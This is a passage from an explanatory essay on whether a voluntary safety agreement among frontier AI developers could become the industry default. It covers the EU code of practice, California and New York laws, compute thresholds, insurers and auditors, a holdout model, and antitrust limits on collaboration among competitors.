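These agreements don't bind companies that haven't signed them, and most barely bind their signatories. One of them could still become the default if other people made it hard to avoid. Legislators could copy it into law, customers or insurers could insist on it, auditors might learn to check only that standard, or its tests might be built into the software that everyone uses. Each of these has begun to happen with some AI rules.

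### Adoption into law

The European Union has gone furthest. Its AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and a month earlier the European Commission published a code of practice explaining how to meet them. Independent experts led the drafting of the code, and about a thousand companies, academics and campaigners commented. Its safety chapter covers models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Signatories must write a safety framework, sort risks into tiers, decide in advance which risks they will accept, and report to the Commission on each model they release. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already been using much the same template for a year or more.

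About two dozen companies signed at the start, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta declined, and no large Chinese developer was on the first list.

Signing the code is voluntary, but developers must comply with the Act whether or not they sign. A signatory can point to the code to show that it complies. A company that refuses to sign must convince the Commission some other way, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This makes the code a default in the strict sense, because a developer selling in Europe will follow it unless it has a reason not to.

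The code may not last, because the Act lets formal European standards replace it. A company that follows one of these standards is legally presumed to meet the duties the standard covers, which is more than the code offers. In 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the first of these standards by April 2025, and they missed the deadline. That request covered high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, but not frontier models. Whoever eventually writes a standard for frontier models could undo the choices in the code, although by then developers and officials will have worked with the code for years.

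The United States has no comparable federal law, so the states have acted first. California's law has applied since January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Each developer must also explain how it takes account of national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". The law sets no limits on what a model may be able to do. A developers' agreement could gain some legal weight through the phrase "industry-consensus best practices" without new legislation.

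New York's legislature passed a stricter bill in June 2025, which would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of serious harm. Before signing it that December, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it much closer to California's law. The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois also requires safety audits, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's briefing *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

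The 2023 template has passed from company policies into a European code and American state law, which is good evidence that the early developers shaped the default. But legislators may only have written down what the companies were already willing to do, as Ohio's legislators did with the state's railway gauge. These laws also let each company decide how strict its framework will be.

One number has spread in the same way. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) described 10<sup>26</sup> training operations as an emerging standard for deciding which models need extra scrutiny. President Biden used it in a 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, but California's law uses the same number. So did an unsuccessful bill in Utah and the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill introduced in July 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White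 House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). A number is easy to copy, and a legislator who picks a different one has to defend the choice. Europe's lower figure of 10<sup>25</sup> has lasted too, so the United States and Europe have different defaults.

### Buyers and insurers

Business customers often ask a software supplier for a SOC 2 report, in which an accountant examines the supplier's security controls. Few suppliers are legally required to get one, but many can't win large contracts without it. Desai (2026) reports in *Schellman CEO* that the accountants' body behind SOC 2 now offers it together with AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents. The certificate involves technical tests every quarter, and AIUC, the company that created it, also insures AI systems. A supplier that needs a SOC 2 report anyway may find AIUC-1 the easiest certificate to add, which would give AIUC-1 an advantage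 over an equally good certificate that isn't offered with SOC 2.

Buyers mostly ask about harm to themselves, though. A bank wants to know whether an AI agent could leak its customers' data. The bank has little reason to pay more for a model that won't help a stranger make a pathogen.

Insurers have more reason to care about harm to outsiders if they would have to pay for it. Trout, who works for AIUC, argues that insurance could improve safety most for catastrophes that harm outsiders. Customers don't punish a developer much for a risk that falls on other people, and a developer can't pay for damage that exceeds its assets. He recommends a single specialised insurer for the few largest developers, ideally a mutual that they own together. Its safety conditions would become the default at once, because those developers couldn't buy this insurance anywhere else.

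Trout doesn't expect such an insurer to appear unless a law requires developers to buy the cover and stops them from insuring themselves through their own subsidiaries. If several insurers competed, one might underprice the risk to win business or accept a superficial check as proof of safety.

### Auditors and test tools

The six companies in the White House Accord have promised to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. An audit firm doing this work must train staff, write checklists and decide what counts as evidence. Once it has done so for one developer, it can audit a second more cheaply by the same method. Auditors' training could then make the method hard to displace, as David argued typists' training did for QWERTY. California has also just passed laws that set up a process for validating AI auditors, as Crowell & Moring note. If the state approved auditors according to their skill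 in one method, it would strengthen that method's lead.

However, there is no single method to learn yet. The accord doesn't specify who may act as an auditor, and Desai points out that it doesn't define independence either. A developer might hire the firm that helped design its controls, or leave a major risk out of the assessment. Desai runs a company that sells accredited audits, so she would gain from stricter rules about who may do them, but the accord does have the gap she describes. If each developer's auditor builds a method around that developer's own controls, the first round of audits could produce many different methods instead of a shared one.

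Shared software is further along. In 2024 the British government's AI Security Institute released Inspect, a free program for testing AI models. It runs a test and records each step in the same format, whichever company built the model. METR, the group that compared the companies' safety frameworks, uses it for its tests. Anyone with the program can run a test that someone else wrote for it, so each new test makes Inspect more useful. This network effect is much like the Model Context Protocol's, and it could likewise make an early lead last.

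But the program doesn't specify which dangers to test for or what score is too high. Two companies could use Inspect and still disagree about whether a model passes, as in the break-in example.

### What holdouts do to an agreement

An invented example shows how the costly parts of a safety standard behave differently from a shared test format. Adopting a safety standard would cost six developers 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, respectively. Each adopter gains 1 for every other adopter, perhaps because audits get cheaper or the public trusts the industry more. A developer that stays out gains and loses nothing, and one that would just break even adopts.

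The developer with no cost adopts first. The developer with a cost of 1 now has one fellow adopter, so it breaks even and joins. The developers with costs of 2, 3 and 4 then break even and join in turn, as each adoption adds one more fellow adopter for the next. The last developer would gain 5 at a cost of 10, so it stays out. Five of the six have now adopted, and the standard looks like a default.

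Now suppose that each holdout also takes business from the adopters, which adds 2 to every adopter's cost:

| Adopters | Holdouts | Gain for each adopter | Costs of the adopters | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 | The two with the highest costs leave |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 6, 7 and 8 | All three leave |

After that, no developer takes up the standard again, because doing so alone would mean facing five holdouts and an extra cost of 10. Even a tiny loss of business would have the same effect here, though more slowly, because the remaining adopter with the highest cost at best breaks even. If the gains were larger, the agreement could survive a small loss.

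Suppose the government now imposes a fine of 6 on every developer that hasn't adopted the standard. If the five early adopters are still in place, the sixth loses 5 by joining and 6 by staying out, so it joins. The other five are then better off than they would be without the standard, because no holdouts remain. But if nobody has adopted yet, the first to do so would lose at least 10, so all six pay the fine. An early agreement that would collapse on its own could therefore determine whether all the developers adopt the standard or none do, if the law arrived before the collapse. With a fine of more than 10, early agreement wouldn't matter, because the developers would adopt the standard anyway.

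### The case that early agreement would be decisive

Only a few companies would need to agree on a standard. Belfield estimated that rules for frontier AI could focus on five to ten of the world's biggest companies, because training the largest models costs so much. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which are planning the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would make up a large part of that group.

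A group that published a detailed text early in 2027 would also find several audiences waiting for it, as the engineers did when they published their boiler code. The companies in the White House Accord need minimum internal standards by the end of January 2027. The signatories of the Paris call have promised a common framework for testing but haven't written it. California's law refers to best practices that the industry has barely begun to agree on.

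Developers would also save money if one set of documents satisfied every government. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, told a Washington panel that the real question was whether the country had "a harmonized national approach or not". Each state that accepted the same text would make it more useful to developers, which would give a safety standard some of the network effect it usually lacks.

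This argument is convincing for definitions, test formats and incident forms, because a developer gains by using the same ones as everyone else and gives up very little. The argument is much less convincing for a rule that would make a company delay a profitable model.

### The case that it wouldn't

Safety standards have weak network effects, so a reluctant developer has little reason to adopt the costly parts just because others have, and competition may even lead adopters to drop them.

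Governments are also divided, and regulators in Brussels, Washington and Beijing can keep different safety tests indefinitely because a model can pass one government's tests without meeting another's. Railway regions with different gauges eventually converted because trains had to cross between them. When American developers called for a common approach in September, the state newspaper China Daily replied that a global framework without China "is not quite global", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. A Chinese developer with few American or European customers would gain little by adopting a standard used in those markets.

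The developer of an open-weight model can meet every standard on the day of release but have no control over what happens to the model afterward. Crowell & Moring make a related point about the White House Accord, which refers to companies that deploy frontier models as well as those that train them. Far more companies deploy models than train them, but only six have signed.

Governments can also override what developers agree on, or the rules another government bases on that agreement. In February 2026 the White House told the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the state's frontier AI bill. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it with a narrower one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on challenges from xAI and the Justice Department, according to Broadband Breakfast's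 *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

As introduced in July, the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from adding their own duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. In November one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, published an outline under which stricter state laws would survive. Democrats are now preparing to take over both houses of Congress in January, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) say in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it isn't yet clear what the party will do about AI. If the developers launch a standard this winter, federal law could be quite different within a year.

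Even so, details sometimes outlast the laws that contain them. The threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations survived the end of Biden's order because legislators elsewhere had already adopted it. The most lasting influence of an early agreement may be on small technical choices like this one, which few politicians care enough about to change.

### Whether it should be decisive

An early standard could lock in an immature test, such as the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> training operations. Governments use the number of operations as a stand-in for danger because they can know it before a model exists. But as training methods improve, a developer can get the same abilities from fewer operations, so a dangerous model could eventually fall below the threshold. Belfield says the threshold is supposed to rise over time so that it covers only a few models. Raising it is harder when several legislatures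 have written it into separate laws, and lowering it would cover companies that had planned to be exempt.

Standard setters could fix the methods of measurement early and leave the pass marks open. Faveri and colleagues studied standards in four other fields, including nanotechnology and telecommunications. They recommend early agreement on definitions and measurement, along with rules that can adapt. California's law requires a state department to recommend updates to its definitions every year. A law could also refer to the latest edition of a standard, as Maryland's did for boilers. That would give a great deal of power to whoever writes the next edition, and companies may find it hard to plan for a test that keeps changing. But waiting for mature tests also has a drawback, because until they exist each developer has to pass only its own tests.

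The second worry is that a standard will keep new companies out. Desai warns that smaller firms may be unable to afford the audits. Legislators have tried to address this by matching duties to company size. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes size-based tiers in the FRONTIER Act, and Utah's bill applied its heaviest duties only to developers that earn at least $500 million a year. Schruers adds that following many inconsistent rules is hardest for small companies, so a single standard might help them.

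Exempting small developers has a drawback, because a model's danger doesn't depend on its owner's revenue. A small company could train a dangerous model cheaply, or make one by modifying an open model. A threshold based on capability would avoid this problem, but someone would have to test the company's model to apply it, and the exemption was meant to spare small companies that expense.

Critics also object to companies writing their own rules. Sarah Myers West of AI Now, a research group critical of the industry, told the Associated Press that self-regulation had "failed to work". In the same article, Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, said that a company could put undue pressure even on outside evaluators it hired.

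The companies' best argument for writing the standard themselves is that nobody else knows the models well enough. Outsiders can't design a realistic test without access to the model and some idea of what it can do. But developers can supply that knowledge without controlling the text. In Europe, independent experts led the drafting of the code of practice, and most of the leading American developers signed it anyway. Formal standards committees may offer less protection from company influence than they appear to. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against business lobbying, reported in January 2025 that more than half the members of the European committee on AI standards worked for companies or consultancies.

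### What competitors may lawfully agree

Competitors that write rules together also have to obey antitrust law. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as those to fix prices or cut output, without considering any benefits. They usually judge standard setting case by case, weighing the benefits against the harm to competition.

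Under this approach, AI developers can probably write a common test for biological risks, warn one another about security flaws and publish a recommended limit, as long as each developer decides for itself whether to follow the test and the limit. A promise to hold back new models for six months would look much more like a joint cut in output. If developers agreed to deny computing power to one that refused the test, a court might treat the agreement as a boycott.

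Good intentions don't make an agreement among competitors legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from bidding against one another on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court replied that competitors can't defend an agreement by claiming that competition itself is unsafe.

A 1988 Supreme Court case involved makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, who wanted to keep plastic conduit out of a private electrical code that many states routinely wrote into law. They recruited 230 people to join the association that published the code and vote against plastic at its annual meeting. Their side won by 394 votes to 390. The Court held that companies' broad freedom to lobby governments didn't cover packing a private association's vote, even though legislators would probably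 adopt the result. Founders of a private AI standards body would face a similar risk if they used it to shut out a rival.

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for the industry to slow down. He wrote that the government wouldn't need to take part in the companies' talks but would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. Sam Altman of OpenAI answered that the companies didn't need to wait for an exemption to start work. Tom's Hardware reports that the Trump administration rejected the idea.

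A waiver might also protect the companies less than it seems to, because a promise by officials not to sue doesn't stop customers from suing. Only Congress could reliably prevent those lawsuits.

Six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) in a federal court in northern California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), they claim that the companies agreed to slow development and that this makes subscriptions less valuable. As evidence, they cite the public replies from Amodei's rivals on the day of the essay and a July statement in which senior employees of several developers described the pressure not to slow down alone.

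The subscribers accept that any one company may slow down by itself. They also don't object to the companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026) notes. Their complaint covers only private agreements between competitors.

SpaceXAI tried to split from the case and take its part to arbitration. The subscribers opposed this in October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). On 16 November, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported that the judge had refused to let the company split off. That ruling didn't decide whether anyone broke the law.

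The subscribers will have to show that the companies made an agreement, since competitors can legally watch one another and independently do the same thing. A judge in the same court considered that distinction in November, in a case about memory chips. She let the case continue because the three manufacturers' alleged simultaneous production cuts looked to her like "hawks flying in formation", according to The Vanguard USA's *DRAM Antitrust Suit vs Samsung, SK hynix, Micron Moves Ahead* (2026), which quotes her order. In his public reply to Amodei, Altman promised to give independent evaluators inside access, but on the pace of development he said only that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier". That seems to be weak evidence that the companies had agreed to cut output, unless private messages show more.

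The lawsuit could still affect what kind of standard the developers write. Crowell & Moring warn that the promise in the White House Accord to "meet regularly to establish standards" may raise antitrust concerns too. Cautious lawyers will steer the companies towards shared tests that each is free to ignore. In the six-developer example, such an agreement would not stop the adopters from leaving. Penalties for holdouts or a joint pause might stop them, but agreeing to either without a law authorizing it would be a serious legal risk for the companies.
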